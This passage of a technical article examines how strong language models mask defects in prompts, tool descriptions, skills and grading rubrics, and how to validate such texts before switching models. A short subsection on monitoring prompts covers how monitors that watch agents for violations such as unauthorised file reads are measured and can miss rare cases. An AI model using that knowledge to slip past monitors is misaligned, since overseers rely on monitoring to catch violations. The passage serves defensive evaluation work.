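| Functionality | Repeated tool names (7,894), confusing account of what the tool does (3,572) | 17.8% | 6.2% |
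| Accuracy | Wrong meaning given for a parameter (3,449), unclear limits on the tool's use (1,137) | 15.9% | 7.1% |
| Completeness | No description of return values (3,093) or of a parameter (1,285) | 14.3% | 8.4% |
| Conciseness | Irrelevant details (2,904), too many technical terms (467) | 10.6% | 9.1% |

All the percentages are low, presumably because several versions competed for each request. A clear statement of the tool's purpose mattered most for requests as brief as "Read file", while completeness mattered more for detailed ones.

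In a second test, Wang and colleagues took ten groups of five real servers that do the same job and improved one server's description in each group. GPT-4o mini chose the improved server 72% of the time. They compare this with the 20% expected from random choice, but don't report how often the model chose the same server before the rewrite.

The experiments show that descriptions influence which tool an agent picks. They are weaker evidence about failures, because an agent that picks a different server for the same job may still complete it. They also provide no direct evidence of masking, because they used only GPT-4o mini and did not compare models of different strength.

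The most common defect, ambiguous tool names, remains untested because the researchers replaced all tool names with random identifiers. A name such as `read_file` is ambiguous only if an agent has loaded two tools that both use it, so many of the 7,894 cases may be harmless in practice. The counts are also rough, because Wang and colleagues report no check of the accuracy of GPT-4o mini's labels and describe the counts as servers in one place and tools in another. But even if half of the 3,449 wrong parameter meanings were labelling mistakes, false statements would be common in published tools.

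Most skills also depart from the published advice on writing them. Hong, Imani and Ahmed (2026), in *From Anatomy to Smells*, collected 26 recommendations from 29 online guides and checked 238 skills from popular code repositories against them. An automatic detector found an average of 10.5 breaches per skill, and only one skill had none. On 53 skills that two of the researchers had labelled by hand, about one in five of the breaches it reported was wrong.

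Many of these breaches are not defects in the sense used here. The most common is that 94% of skills have no text discouraging the agent from talking itself out of required steps, but some models may not need such text. The lack of an instruction to check the result, found in 69% of skills, is a more plausible latent defect, since GPT-4.1 mini often skipped such checks in the experiments by Lan and colleagues.

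Hong and colleagues also followed 142 skills through successive versions and found that skill authors rarely removed existing breaches. This is consistent with the breaches causing no visible failures, but the skill authors may also have disagreed with the advice or never read it.

Anthropic has observed Claude working around defects in its instructions. Staff who read transcripts of the company's internal use of Claude Code found several conflicting messages in a single request, such as "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments". The system prompt, the skills and the user's request conflicted because they had different authors and purposes. According to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), Claude can generally work out what the user wants but has to think more carefully first. The company gives no figures for how often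 this happens or how much extra thinking it takes.

### A buying assistant on a smaller model

Among working systems, a shopping assistant described in *We Made a Client's AI Worse On Purpose* (Griffin, 2026) best fits the masking hypothesis. The assistant passed all eight of its test scenarios on Claude Sonnet. Spiral Scout, a consultancy that advises the team behind it, told them to switch to the smaller Claude Haiku, and the assistant then passed only one. After four weeks of repairs, it passed all eight on Haiku at about a tenth of the token cost.

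One of its tools failed about 10% of the time on the larger model and 80% of the time on Haiku. After the team rewrote the tool's description and constrained its arguments, it succeeded about 95% of the time on Haiku. Work on the tools, mostly their names and parameter definitions, raised the score from one scenario to four. Rewriting the system prompt added the other four. The prompt had grown to 14,000 characters of patches that mixed conversational style, goals and advice on tools in no particular order.

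Even with only eight scenarios, chance is a very unlikely explanation for the original drop. If both models had the same success rate and the scenarios were independent, a gap this large would occur only about once in 700 comparisons. But passing all eight is weak evidence that the repaired assistant is reliable. A system that succeeds 70% of the time would pass all eight about 6% of the time, and the team may have fitted its repairs to those scenarios.

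Even on Sonnet, the tool's fault was hidden only in the final score, since a 10% failure rate would probably show up within a few dozen calls. Griffin recalls watching a strong model get around a broken tool by chaining two others, which produced a result "that should never have existed".

The repaired tool worked more often on Haiku than the faulty one had on Sonnet, so the bad description was probably causing failures on both models. Griffin doesn't say how often the repaired tool fails on Sonnet, so we can't tell whether Sonnet had compensated for the defect or started from a higher success rate. Griffin reports that the assistant later ran better on Sonnet than the original build ever had, but the eight scenarios could not have measured an improvement because the original had already passed them all.

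Spiral Scout sells audits and repairs of AI agents and advertises both in the post, so it benefits from reporting that a working agent had many hidden faults. Griffin also does not report rerunning the unrepaired assistant on Haiku at the end of the four weeks as a control, or testing the tool and prompt changes separately. The explanation for each gain therefore depends on the team's judgement.

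The case is still useful because the prompt is realistic. Planting one defect in an otherwise clear description would not produce anything like its 14,000 characters of accumulated patches. A prompt can end up like this when a team adds a sentence after each failure and tests the result on a model that still performs well as the prompt becomes more disordered.

Griffin's general claim that smaller models' failures are easy to diagnose is less convincing. He writes that a smaller model stops with a message that it cannot complete the task, but in Huang's results with planted documentation defects, many of the weaker model's failures were silent.

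### Two larger companies that changed models

Published cases can't show how often changing models exposes defects, because a consultancy has reason to publish its most dramatic cases and a team whose prompt worked on the new model immediately has little to write about. Accounts from Dropbox and Verint, a supplier of customer-service software, at least include measurements, and the two companies had quite different experiences.

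Dropbox uses a language model to rate how relevant a document is to a search query, from 1 to 5. *How we optimized Dash's relevance judge with DSPy* (Wang and Meyerzon, 2026) describes moving this judge from OpenAI's o3 to cheaper models. The company's engineers measured the judge's disagreement with human raters by the average squared difference between the two ratings, scaled from 0 to 100. They counted replies in broken JSON, which other programs couldn't read, as completely wrong.

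The prompt the team had tuned for o3 did worse on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model. Software that repeatedly revised the prompt in response to disagreements with human raters reduced the error from 8.83 to 4.86. On the much smaller gemma-3-12b, the original prompt produced 358 malformed replies out of 856. An optimised prompt cut this to nine and reduced the error from 46.88 to 17.26.

Dropbox still found gemma-3-12b too weak for its most demanding uses. Much of the original failure evidently came from how the prompt handled the output format, and the remaining error may come from the model's limited ability.

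Wang and Meyerzon do not publish the prompts, so a reader can't tell whether the optimiser supplied missing information or adapted sound instructions to a different model. Some changes could have introduced new defects. In early trials, the optimiser copied keywords and usernames from the training examples into the prompt and sometimes changed the rating scale, so the engineers had to forbid both.

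The prompt could also be improved for o3 itself. When o3's ratings differed substantially from people's, the engineers turned the explanations into one-line rules and let the optimiser choose which to include. One rule lowers the rating of documents more than a year old, unless they are clearly evergreen. Adding such rules improved o3's agreement with the raters, so even the strong model had not inferred everything they wanted.

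*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes an easier case at Verint. The company's question-answering system handles 5.3 million chats a month and ran on Claude 3 Haiku, which was approaching retirement. The engineers tried the existing prompt on 11 candidate models. Six answered more questions correctly than Haiku on both test sets, by margins unlikely to be due to chance.

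Casey and colleagues also tested five rewritten prompts on one of the candidates, Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. None was clearly better than the original, which they conclude "generalizes surprisingly well across models".

The exceptions concerned format. Verint's software requires answers in a particular XML structure, and the engineers rejected two gpt-oss models because they could not produce it consistently. Qwen3-32B had a similar problem, which the engineers quickly solved by adding correctly formatted examples to the prompt. The original model had evidently managed without the examples, so their absence was a latent defect that appeared only with a different model. Casey and colleagues don't report trying the same examples on the gpt-oss models.

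Dropbox and Verint may have had different results partly because they changed models in different directions. Dropbox developed its prompt on a leading model and moved to cheaper ones, whereas Verint started from a small, old model and mostly tried newer ones. This fits Griffin's advice that moving a system from a small model to a larger one is easier than the reverse. But the two companies' tasks, metrics and prompts also differ, and the gpt-oss failures don't fit this explanation well, because those models are much newer than Claude 3 Haiku.

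### The same skills on three Claude models

*Your skill works on opus. Does it make haiku worse?* (2026) compares three models of different strength (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6) with and without three skills for the programming environment Node.js. The post is by Tessl, a company that makes tools for developing and testing skills, and it promotes the tool that produced the results.

A skill for Fastify, a web server framework, raised Haiku's score from 34% to 89%, Sonnet's from 49% to 97% and Opus's from 58% to 100%. Haiku gained the most points, but it also had the most room to improve. Its remaining gap from Opus could come from defects in the skill or from Haiku's lower ability, and the test doesn't distinguish between the two.

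The clearest problems in the comparison affected the strong model too. In a scenario about concurrent programming, Opus scored 84% with the relevant skill, but all three models scored zero on the same three criteria. One of these was transforming data with an asynchronous generator. According to Tessl, the skill explains this conceptually but gives no concrete example. A developer could have found this gap by reading Opus's results criterion by criterion, without running a weaker model.

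Tessl attributes such universal failures to the skill. Some may instead come from faults in the test, because the tool generates the scenarios and grading criteria from the skill's text. For example, one criterion required a caching method, although Tessl's diagnosis suggests the skill probably recommends caching for a different kind of task.

Another skill made two models worse at writing commit messages, the short notes that accompany a change to a program. Its confusing instructions about a footer led them to leave the footer out. Opus fell from 97% to 90% and Haiku from 90% to 86%, while Sonnet stayed at 100%. The differences are small and come from a single scenario, but they don't support the idea that the strongest model is least affected by unclear text.

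A larger comparison by Tessl (2026) tested 11 skills on eight models. Average scores rose for every model, with gains ranging from 11.3 points for gpt-5-codex to 23.1 points for Haiku 4.5. These averages can still hide individual skills that do harm, as in the commit-message scenario.

### When the newer model is the problem

Tursio, which makes search software for businesses, had problems when it moved to newer models. Its application translates questions such as "Show top 3 city by lineitem count before Dec 2003" into database operations. The developers built it on GPT-4-32k in 2023 and had to replace that model before OpenAI shut it down in June 2025.

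Tripathi, Nema and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Migration*, report how the old prompts did on the company's regression tests, which check that existing functions still work:

| Model | Prompts | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-32k | Old | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | Old | 98% |
| GPT-4.5-preview | Old | 97.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Rewritten | 100% |

The old prompt for extracting search filters had a few short instructions and some examples. GPT-4-32k filled in what the prompt left out, but GPT-4.1 often did not. For instance, it failed to sort results by date when a question was about a trend "over time". The rewritten prompt tells the model to infer columns that the question only implies and specifies what to return when there are no filters. Some prompts grew from a few lines to a page.

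GPT-4.1 could make these inferences, since it passed every test with the rewritten prompts, but it was less likely than the older model to make them without an instruction. OpenAI warns in its guide to GPT-4.1, which Tripathi and colleagues quote, that the model follows explicit instructions more closely and infers implicit rules less strongly. The old prompts therefore contained latent defects that an older model masked and a newer one exposed. A developer who expects only weaker models to expose defects would have missed these.

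The table probably exaggerates the advantage of GPT-4-32k. The developers had adjusted their prompts until that model passed every test, so a different model could at best equal it. The paper doesn't report how the old model did with the new prompts. It also doesn't give the number of tests, so the difference between 98% and 97.3% is hard to judge.

Other systems have also needed changes when their developers adopted a new model. The code editor Cursor used a prompt section that told the model to be thorough and get the full picture before replying. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide*, this had worked well with older models, but GPT-5 already gathered a lot of context and responded by searching repeatedly on small tasks, so Cursor softened the wording. Cognition rebuilt its coding agent, Devin, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the model worked in ways that "broke our assumptions" (*Rebuilding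 Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5*, 2025). OpenAI's *Prompt guidance* advises developers who move to GPT-6.2 Astra to revisit instructions such as "be concise", because that model is already more concise by default.

The GPT-5 guide warns that contradictory or vague instructions can harm GPT-5 more than other models, because it uses reasoning tokens trying to reconcile them where another model might pick one at random. OpenAI's example is a medical scheduling prompt that forbids appointments without the patient's recorded consent, then calls for assigning a slot without contacting the patient. Anthropic also observes that conflicting instructions require extra thought, but the companies differ on how well their models cope, and neither publishes measurements that would settle the matter.

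On public benchmarks too, an upgrade can make some results worse even when the average improves. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, ran 300 instruction-following prompts 50 times on each of three OpenAI models. Moving from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 raised the average success rate by 1.9 points, but the rate fell by at least 20 points on 8.3% of the prompts. Moving from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol lowered the average by 3.9 points under strict grading, but by only 0.04 points when the grader ignored surface formatting. The larger drop would apply to a system like Verint's, in which another program has to read the output.

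The effect of an upgrade also depends on the prompt. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* compares two published prompts for the kind of judging that Dropbox does. Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini lowered exact agreement with human ratings on one dataset from 55.8% to 35.6% with the first prompt, but raised it from 39.0% to 45.1% with the second.

Newer models can also lead developers to delete prompt text that older ones need. Anthropic removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5 and measured no loss on its coding evaluations. One deleted rule was to write no comments by default, because earlier models often wrote incorrect ones. A test that checks only whether the code runs would not detect incorrect comments, and they may return if an older model takes over part of the work.

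## How to validate an artefact before another model runs it

Many of the teams described above discovered the defects in their prompts and tools only after changing models. A developer planning such a change can look for defects beforehand, using methods that differ in which defects they catch and how much they cost.

### Testing on the model that will run it

The most direct method is to run the artefact on the target model. Anthropic recommends this for skills and suggests checking whether the skill gives Haiku enough guidance, is clear and efficient for Sonnet, and avoids over-explaining for Opus. The targets should include any fallback model and any cheaper model that handles delegated tasks. The tests should use the harness and reasoning effort planned for production, since both can change the result.

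Running the test suite on each target model catches any problem that model has with the test cases, but it doesn't show whether the cause is a defect, a poor fit or the capability floor. It also doesn't show how the next model will do. Each target needs one pass through the suite, which usually takes little compute if the model is small.

The main risk is an evaluation suite that is too small. Anthropic's checklist sets a minimum of three evaluations, but a skill that fails one time in five passes three in a row about half the time. Three evaluations are therefore too few to approve moving a skill to another model, though they are enough to start writing one.

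Anthropic also recommends watching how the model uses the skill's files. If the model misses a reference to an important file or never opens one it should need, the skill may have a structural problem even if the task succeeds.

### Stepping down through weaker models

A downgrade test can expose a defect before the developer has chosen a target model. In Phoenix, a strong model writes a skill, starts a sub-agent to try it, reads the sub-agent's log and corrects the skill. Each time the sub-agent succeeds twice in a row, a weaker model replaces it, going from Opus to Sonnet to Haiku. Opus is meant to expose missing steps, Sonnet ambiguous wording, and Haiku broken references and conflicts, but defects didn't divide so neatly by tier in the experiments described earlier.

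Requiring two successes in a row is too lenient. A skill that works half the time will pass after six runs on average, even if none of the edits made a difference. A developer should set the number of runs in advance and test the skill on cases that the repairing model has not seen.

The most sensitive model, as calculated earlier, is one that succeeds on somewhat more than half the cases when the artefact is sound, so the smallest model is not always a useful choice. A weaker model from the same family is a sensible first choice because models in one family more often do best with the same wording. A model from another family may reveal more hidden assumptions, but more of its failures will probably come from poor fit.

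The downgrade test is best at catching omissions that a strong model can infer and a weak one can't. It misses rule violations that the grader doesn't check, as with the deleted prohibitions in AM-Bench. It also misses defects that affect the stronger model more, such as the prompts that worked on GPT-4-32k and failed on GPT-4.1. The runs take few resources, and most of the effort is the time people spend working out why the weak model failed.

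### Checking requirements one at a time

A pass/fail result on the whole task doesn't show which requirements the model met because the artefact stated them and which it met by default. To find out, the developer lists every known requirement, including those the artefact leaves out, and checks each output against each one. The list can come from the tool's code, company policy and past complaints, and a language model can suggest additions.

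Comparing the models is then much more informative. If the strong model meets an unstated requirement in 99% of outputs and the weak model in 60%, the omission is a latent defect for anyone planning to use the weak model.

Each requirement needs test cases that it applies to. In the calendar example, these are the 132 dates a year that can lead to a wrong booking without raising an error. A suite with ten such dates would test the missing date format better than one with 100 random bookings that mostly fall late in the month.

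The method can't check a requirement that nobody has thought of. The number of verdicts also grows with the length of the list, so 20 requirements and 50 outputs need 1,000 verdicts per model. A script can check format, but a language model has to judge most of the rest, and its reliability then needs checking too.

### Planting defects to test the test suite

A developer can check whether the suite would detect a defect by deleting a necessary fact from a copy of the artefact, or replacing it with a false statement, and running the suite again. Software engineers do the same with programs and call it mutation testing.

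If the strong model's score doesn't change, the likely explanations are that no test case depended on the fact, the grader didn't check the result, or the model compensated. You can usually tell which one applies by reading a few transcripts. If the score stays the same for eight out of ten planted defects, a perfect score on the real artefact is weak evidence that it has no defects of those eight kinds.

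A drop in the score can also be hard to interpret, as He, Dong and colleagues (2026) show in *SSCBench*. They planted faults in customer-service tasks from τ-bench. One fault makes a tool confirm a change to a flight reservation without making it. An agent can discover this by rereading the reservation. If it tells the customer that the flight has changed, it may have seen the evidence and ignored it, or never checked.

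The team therefore recorded when the contradicting evidence appeared in the agent's context and when the agent first used the false information. In 101 of 141 comparable runs with this fault, the agent relied on the false confirmation:

- In 57 of these runs, it never saw the unchanged reservation.
- In 27, it saw the reservation only after using the false information.
- In 17, it had already seen the reservation and relied on the confirmation anyway.

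Only the last group shows an agent overlooking evidence in front of it. A developer who reported a 72% rate of failing to notice contradictions would overstate the true rate more than fivefold, although agents did fail to check in all 101 runs.

The models differed mostly in whether they reread the reservation in time. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in all 29 of its runs and relied on the false confirmation once. GPT-5.6 Terra did so in only two of 25 runs and relied on the false confirmation in all 25. In a separate check, removing interface wording that cued the models to reread the reservation raised the number of runs that relied on the false confirmation from 76 of 115 to all 115. Much of the tolerance that a tester might attribute to the models therefore came from a cue in the software.

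For each planted defect, a developer should record whether the correct information was available anywhere, whether the model used the wrong value, and whether it had seen the correct information first. He and colleagues included a fault only if an agent could find the correct information in time with the ordinary tools. Without that condition, even the best model could avoid the error only by luck.

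Testing ten planted defects this way, with 20 runs each on two models, takes 400 runs. People also have to read some of the transcripts, because automatic analysis in the same study usually detected that an agent had relied on a fault but did not reliably find where it first did so. Planted defects may also be easier or harder to notice than accidental ones.

### Testing a tool's description against the tool

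*ToolFuzz* (Milev, Balunović and colleagues, 2025) automatically searches tool descriptions for defects. It combines language models with fuzzing, a standard technique that feeds a program many generated inputs to make it fail.

To find crashes, the system calls the tool directly and collects inputs that cause an error. A language model checks whether the tool's description permits each input and, if so, writes an ordinary user request that would lead an agent to use it. The system then gives the request to an agent and watches for an error. In the calendar example, it would soon find that 03/25/2026 causes an error although the schema accepts any string.

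The system looks for wrong answers by writing several versions of one request, such as "Find grocery store near San Jose" and "Find supermarket near SJ USA". It flags them only if the agent's calls differ, the tool's results differ, and the agent's answers don't match what a language model expected.

One defect it found closely resembles the missing date format. The description of a tool for searching PubMed, a database of medical papers, omitted the tool's special syntax for publication dates. When asked for cancer papers from 2020, the agent just added "2020" to its search terms and got a paper from 2024. Once the description included the syntax, the agent's query returned papers from the right year.

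ToolFuzz found 41 distinct kinds of crash using 3,297 requests across 32 public tools and 35 that the researchers wrote. Test requests that GPT-4o wrote from each tool's description and source code exposed 42 kinds, but this took 20,440 requests. ToolFuzz also flagged 1,156 requests for wrong answers. Human reviewers judged 622 of these to be real failures and 534 (46%) to be false alarms. Many requests are variations on the same question, so the 622 failures should not be counted as 622 separate defects.

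The researchers also had a language model rewrite descriptions, both with and without being given the failures ToolFuzz found. The table shows how many tasks an agent based on GPT-4o mini completed.

| Tools | Original description | Rewritten without the failures | Rewritten with the failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal | 21.5% | 25.4% | 30.4% |
| File management | 22.2% | 30.1% | 33.4% |
| GitHub | 62.6% | 64.5% | 68.8% |

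The failures helped in all three cases, but for file management most of the gain came from rewriting alone. Giving the language model the source code as well raised the file-management score to 31.9% without ToolFuzz.

Masking can affect ToolFuzz as well. It finds crashing inputs by calling the tool directly, but it counts a crash only if the agent then makes a bad call. If the agent runs on a strong model that infers the date format, ToolFuzz won't report the defect, so a developer should run the search with a weak model. Even then, a model that always writes the month first will make the same wrong call for "5 March" and "the fifth of March", and ToolFuzz won't flag the calls because they agree.

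### Counting effort as well as success

Logs of calls, retries and tokens can expose a defect that the strong model works around by probing or trying again. In *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) trained small models to recover from tool failures. They found almost no correlation (0.12) between the models' success rates and their efficiency, defined as one divided by the average number of steps. Step counts therefore provide information that success rates don't, though not necessarily about the artefact.

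A high step count is hard to interpret on its own because nobody knows how many steps the task should take. The developer should compare two versions of the artefact on the same cases, measuring effort only where both succeed. The earlier experiments showed that the average and the longest runs are more informative than a typical run, and that identical versions can differ considerably by chance.

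This method takes almost no effort if the system already keeps logs. It misses defects that the model resolves without extra work, such as an unspecified date format that it copies from an earlier booking.

### Using disagreement between models

If several models read the same text and act on it differently, the text may be ambiguous. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on OpenAI's model spec, a public document that sets out how the company's models should behave. They gave 12 models over 300,000 generated requests that force a choice between two values, such as following an instruction and protecting a business.

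The researchers scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each value. They then calculated the standard deviation of the models' scores for each value and used the larger result as the measure of disagreement. If half the models score 1 on a value and half score 5, the standard deviation is 2. They treated disagreement of 1.5 or more as high.

Three of the 12 models (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) then judged whether answers from the five OpenAI models, including o3's own, complied with the spec. All five failed in 9.7% of the requests with high disagreement among those models and in 0.7% of those with low disagreement. If quite different answers all fail, it may be impossible to comply fully. The researchers read examples and found principles that contradicted each other, such as assuming good intentions and withholding potentially dangerous information.

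Disagreement is therefore useful for deciding which cases to read first, but it doesn't prove that the text is defective. In about 90% of the high-disagreement requests, at least one model passed. Any two judges agreed on only 68% to 77% of answers, partly because they interpreted the spec differently.

The method also misses mistakes that all the models share. In one example, all five refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the spec says no topic is off limits. In Huang's tests on BFCL, Luna and Sol often made the same wrong call.

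To test a tool schema, a developer can give three models the schema and the same 20 requests, record the arguments they write without executing the calls, and read the cases where the arguments differ. This takes only 60 model calls. It works best if the models see only the schema and the requests, since other context, such as old bookings, would help all three agree on a date format even if the schema doesn't specify one.

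#### Agreement is not the goal

Once disagreement has located an unclear passage, having a model rewrite it until the others agree may not bring their judgements closer to those of human experts. Han and Kim (2026) tested this approach in *Agreement Without Alignment*, using five models as judges of summaries, medical conversations and chat. An editor model rewrote the parts of each rubric on which the judges disagreed most. For summaries, agreement among the judges rose from 0.577 to 0.646 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but their agreement with human experts did not measurably change. For the other two tasks, neither kind of agreement clearly improved.

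In the calendar example, an editor could add "use MM/DD/YYYY" to the schema, and every model would then agree on the wrong format. Han and Kim recommend using disagreement between models to find the unclear passage, then using human labels or the original instructions to decide what it should mean.

### Reading a repair on two models

These methods produce suspected defects. To find out whether one is real, the developer repairs it and runs both versions on both models. Suppose the repair firm adds the date format to its schema and gets these success rates:

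| | Original schema | Repaired schema |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 96% | 97% |
| Weak model | 41% | 88% |

The repair helps the weak model a lot and the strong model hardly at all, which suggests that the strong model had masked a defect. The strong model was probably compensating, because it would have scored only about 75% with the original schema if the defect had lowered its log-odds of success as much as the weak model's.

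Different results would require different decisions. The last column gives the approximate number of runs per version, calculated with the earlier formula or a 95% confidence interval.

| Strong model | Weak model | Likely reading | Runs needed per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% to 97% | 41% to 88% | A defect | 20 on the weak model to see the gain, 70 on the strong one to rule out a loss above 5 points |
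| 96% to 96% | 41% to 44% | A capability floor | 380 on the weak model to rule out a gain above 10 points |
| 96% to 89% | 41% to 70% | A need for separate versions | 40 on the weak model to see the gain, 220 on the strong one to see the loss |

The second reading needs the most runs because it is hard to show that a repair did almost nothing. With 20 runs per version, a rise from 41% to 44% is compatible with a true effect anywhere from a 28-point loss to a 34-point gain.

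A capability floor is the easiest diagnosis to get wrong. The same numbers would appear if the developer had repaired the wrong sentence, or if the schema had a shape that the weak model can't use. Before blaming the model, the developer should give it the correct date string and see whether it can complete the booking, or try the same information in a different structure. If the model still fails when it has every fact in a form it normally handles well, a capability floor is the best explanation.

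In the third case, the edit does make the strong model perform worse, but the developer should try a shorter edit before maintaining two versions. The first edit may have combined one necessary fact with a page of instructions that caused the decline.

If both models improve substantially, as they did with the repaired spreadsheet skill, the defect was already harming the strong model.

All these numbers hold only if the runs are independent. Running ten cases 22 times each is less informative than running 220 different cases, because repeats of one case tend to succeed or fail together. If someone wrote the repair by studying particular failures, the comparison also needs new cases, because any gain on the old ones may come from tailoring the repair to them.

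### Grading and monitoring prompts

A rubric is also an artefact, and a defect in it can distort every evaluation that uses it. Teams often write a rubric with a strong model as the judge, then switch to a cheaper model because grading every output with the strong one is expensive.

Han and Kim found a clear example in a medical rubric. An answer meets one criterion only if it does *not* ask the user a follow-up question. Given an answer made up entirely of questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that it should fail, then marked the criterion as met. GPT-6 Luna also passed the answer. A developer could remove this source of error by rewording the criterion so that "met" means the answer asked a question, then reversing the score in code.

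How much a cheaper judge loses depends on the test. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared 21 judges on the same sets of labelled answers. They used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

MT-Bench has human experts' preferences between two answers. JudgeBench has pairs in which one answer is objectively correct.

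| Judge | Kappa on MT-Bench | Kappa on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 | 0.875 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.435 | 0.653 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.457 | 0.606 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.376 | 0.372 |

The two GPT models differ modestly on MT-Bench, but the smaller one is far worse on JudgeBench, so a developer who compared them only on MT-Bench would miss the larger gap. Haiku also beat the more expensive GPT-5.4 on JudgeBench, so a higher price doesn't guarantee a better judge. These results measure the judges' ability with one general prompt and don't show whether that prompt has a defect.

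*PRBench* (2025) is a better example for developers because it checks the judges with the rubric they will use. Each judge and two experts graded answers to 101 professional tasks. GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts at a kappa of 0.605, o4-mini at 0.603 and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 0.535, while the experts agreed with each other at 0.589. The team chose o4-mini because it was cheaper and just as good. Without the experts' grades, the team couldn't have known that o4-mini was safe to use and that Claude Haiku 4.5, also inexpensive, was worse.

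Comparing the old judge with the new one is not enough, because either could be wrong. In *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (2026), two small models, GPT-5.4 nano and the larger GPT-5.4 mini, judged whether a reply contained a genuine follow-up. They agreed on 81.7% of cases, but the measured rate of follow-ups was 26.6% with nano and 18.5% with mini. Blinded human reviewers sided with mini, so the researchers stopped using nano.

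#### When a cheap judge is good enough

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against worrying about cheap judges. Six inexpensive judges graded answers to 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations. The choice of judge explained only 0.2% of the variation in scores, and judges based on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 gave almost the same marks.

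Lin then removed parts of the rubric. On the 12 questions in this test, deleting the detailed criteria made no measurable difference if the official answer remained. When Lin deleted the official answer too, the share of variation that reflected real differences between answers fell from 0.888 to 0.628, scores rose by 7.4% of full marks, and the judges' reasoning effort mattered again.

This fits the earlier account of masking. If the rubric contains the answer, the judge has little to infer, so a cheap model does well. Otherwise, the result depends on the judge's ability. Lin had no human graders, so the experiment shows that the judges agreed with each other but not whether an examiner would agree with them. The judges did give blank papers zero every time and the official answers nearly full marks. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) also found that changing the judge made little difference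 with a checklist. When Haiku or Opus regraded the reports, their verdicts matched the original ones on 98.6% to 99.5% of them.

A developer can expect fewer problems with a rubric that includes reference answers or simple checks, but still needs human labels to confirm this.

#### Prompts that watch for rare events

A model given a monitoring prompt watches an agent's actions for violations, such as reading files without permission. Violations are usually rare, so the monitor's overall agreement with human reviewers is misleading. If violations occur in 2% of runs, a monitor that never reports anything agrees with reviewers 98% of the time, but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is zero.

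A judge can also be reliable for one kind of violation and unreliable for another. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash had a kappa of 0.85 for violations that involved reading files, but its scores on four other measures ranged from −0.02 to 0.37. Some of those scores are low because the violations were rare, and a few disagreements on rare cases can bring kappa close to zero.

The developer should therefore measure separately how many violations the monitor catches and how many violation-free runs it flags. If 2% of runs contain violations, finding 50 means reading about 2,500 runs, so planting violations is often more practical. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends a similar test for graders, using defect pairs to measure leniency. For example, the grader could score a good output and a copy with one known fault. If both get the same mark, the grader is too lenient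 about that fault.

#### How to recheck a judge

People label a set of outputs that nobody used to write the grading prompt, and both judges grade the same outputs with the unchanged prompt. The developer then compares each judge with the human labels, criterion by criterion. With 200 labels, an agreement rate of 85% has a margin of error of about 5 points. Some disagreement is noise, since running an identical rubric twice on the same judge changed 5.5% of 200 labels in *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026).

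Testing candidate judges mostly takes human time. Han and Kim paid $237 for about 130,000 judge requests, so running several candidates on a few hundred labelled outputs should cost very little.

A new version of the same judge needs checking too. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) found that replacing the judge while keeping the prompt changed 37% to 59% of the items selected as the top 30%. It proposes scoring 48 fixed items with the new judge before deployment to see whether the scores need recalibrating.

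### False alarms and longer texts

Testing on weaker models can raise false alarms, which take time to investigate. A weak model may fail because it can't use a sound schema, as Gemma-4-12B did with merged tools. A failure is therefore a reason to inspect the artefact, but it doesn't prove a defect. Before changing the text, a reviewer should be able to identify a statement that is missing, ambiguous, contradictory or false, and the repair should help on new cases. If no one can find such a fault, the artefact may be sound and the weak model unsuitable.

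A developer may reasonably skip a downgrade test if the system will only ever run on the strong model. But a masked defect can still cause occasional failures on that model, and more on harder tasks.

A related objection is that repairs for weak models burden strong ones. The harm can be severe, as when Gemini 3.5 Flash collapsed on spreadsheets while using a small model's skills. Even accurate additions make a prompt longer. Anthropic's question about over-explaining to Opus addresses this problem, and the comparison on two models will detect any large loss.

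Many repairs don't need a longer prompt. For example, the stricter calendar tool suggested earlier could show the right format in its error message. Anthropic recommends scripts for operations that should always run the same way, error messages that list the valid options, and separate reference files that the model opens only when it needs them. A strong model rarely triggers the error or opens the extra file, so this help for the weak model rarely affects it.

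### One text or one for each model

The most serious alternative to these repairs is to optimise a separate prompt for each model instead of looking for a single text that suits them all. In *Optimization before Evaluation*, Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2025) argue for doing this before choosing a model. They tested five models on eight datasets, three public and five from the software company SAP, first with one standard prompt and then with prompts optimised for each model.

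Optimisation often changed how the models ranked. The average correlation between the rankings before and after was only 0.23, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the best model after optimisation had only 8 billion parameters. A developer who rejects a cheap model because it does badly with the strong model's prompt may therefore be rejecting a good option.

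The evidence is suggestive but limited. All five models date from 2024, and they are so closely matched that their ranking can change easily. Optimisation also lowered some scores. Sadjoli and colleagues didn't repeat the optimisation to measure chance variation, or test whether a prompt optimised for one model would help another.

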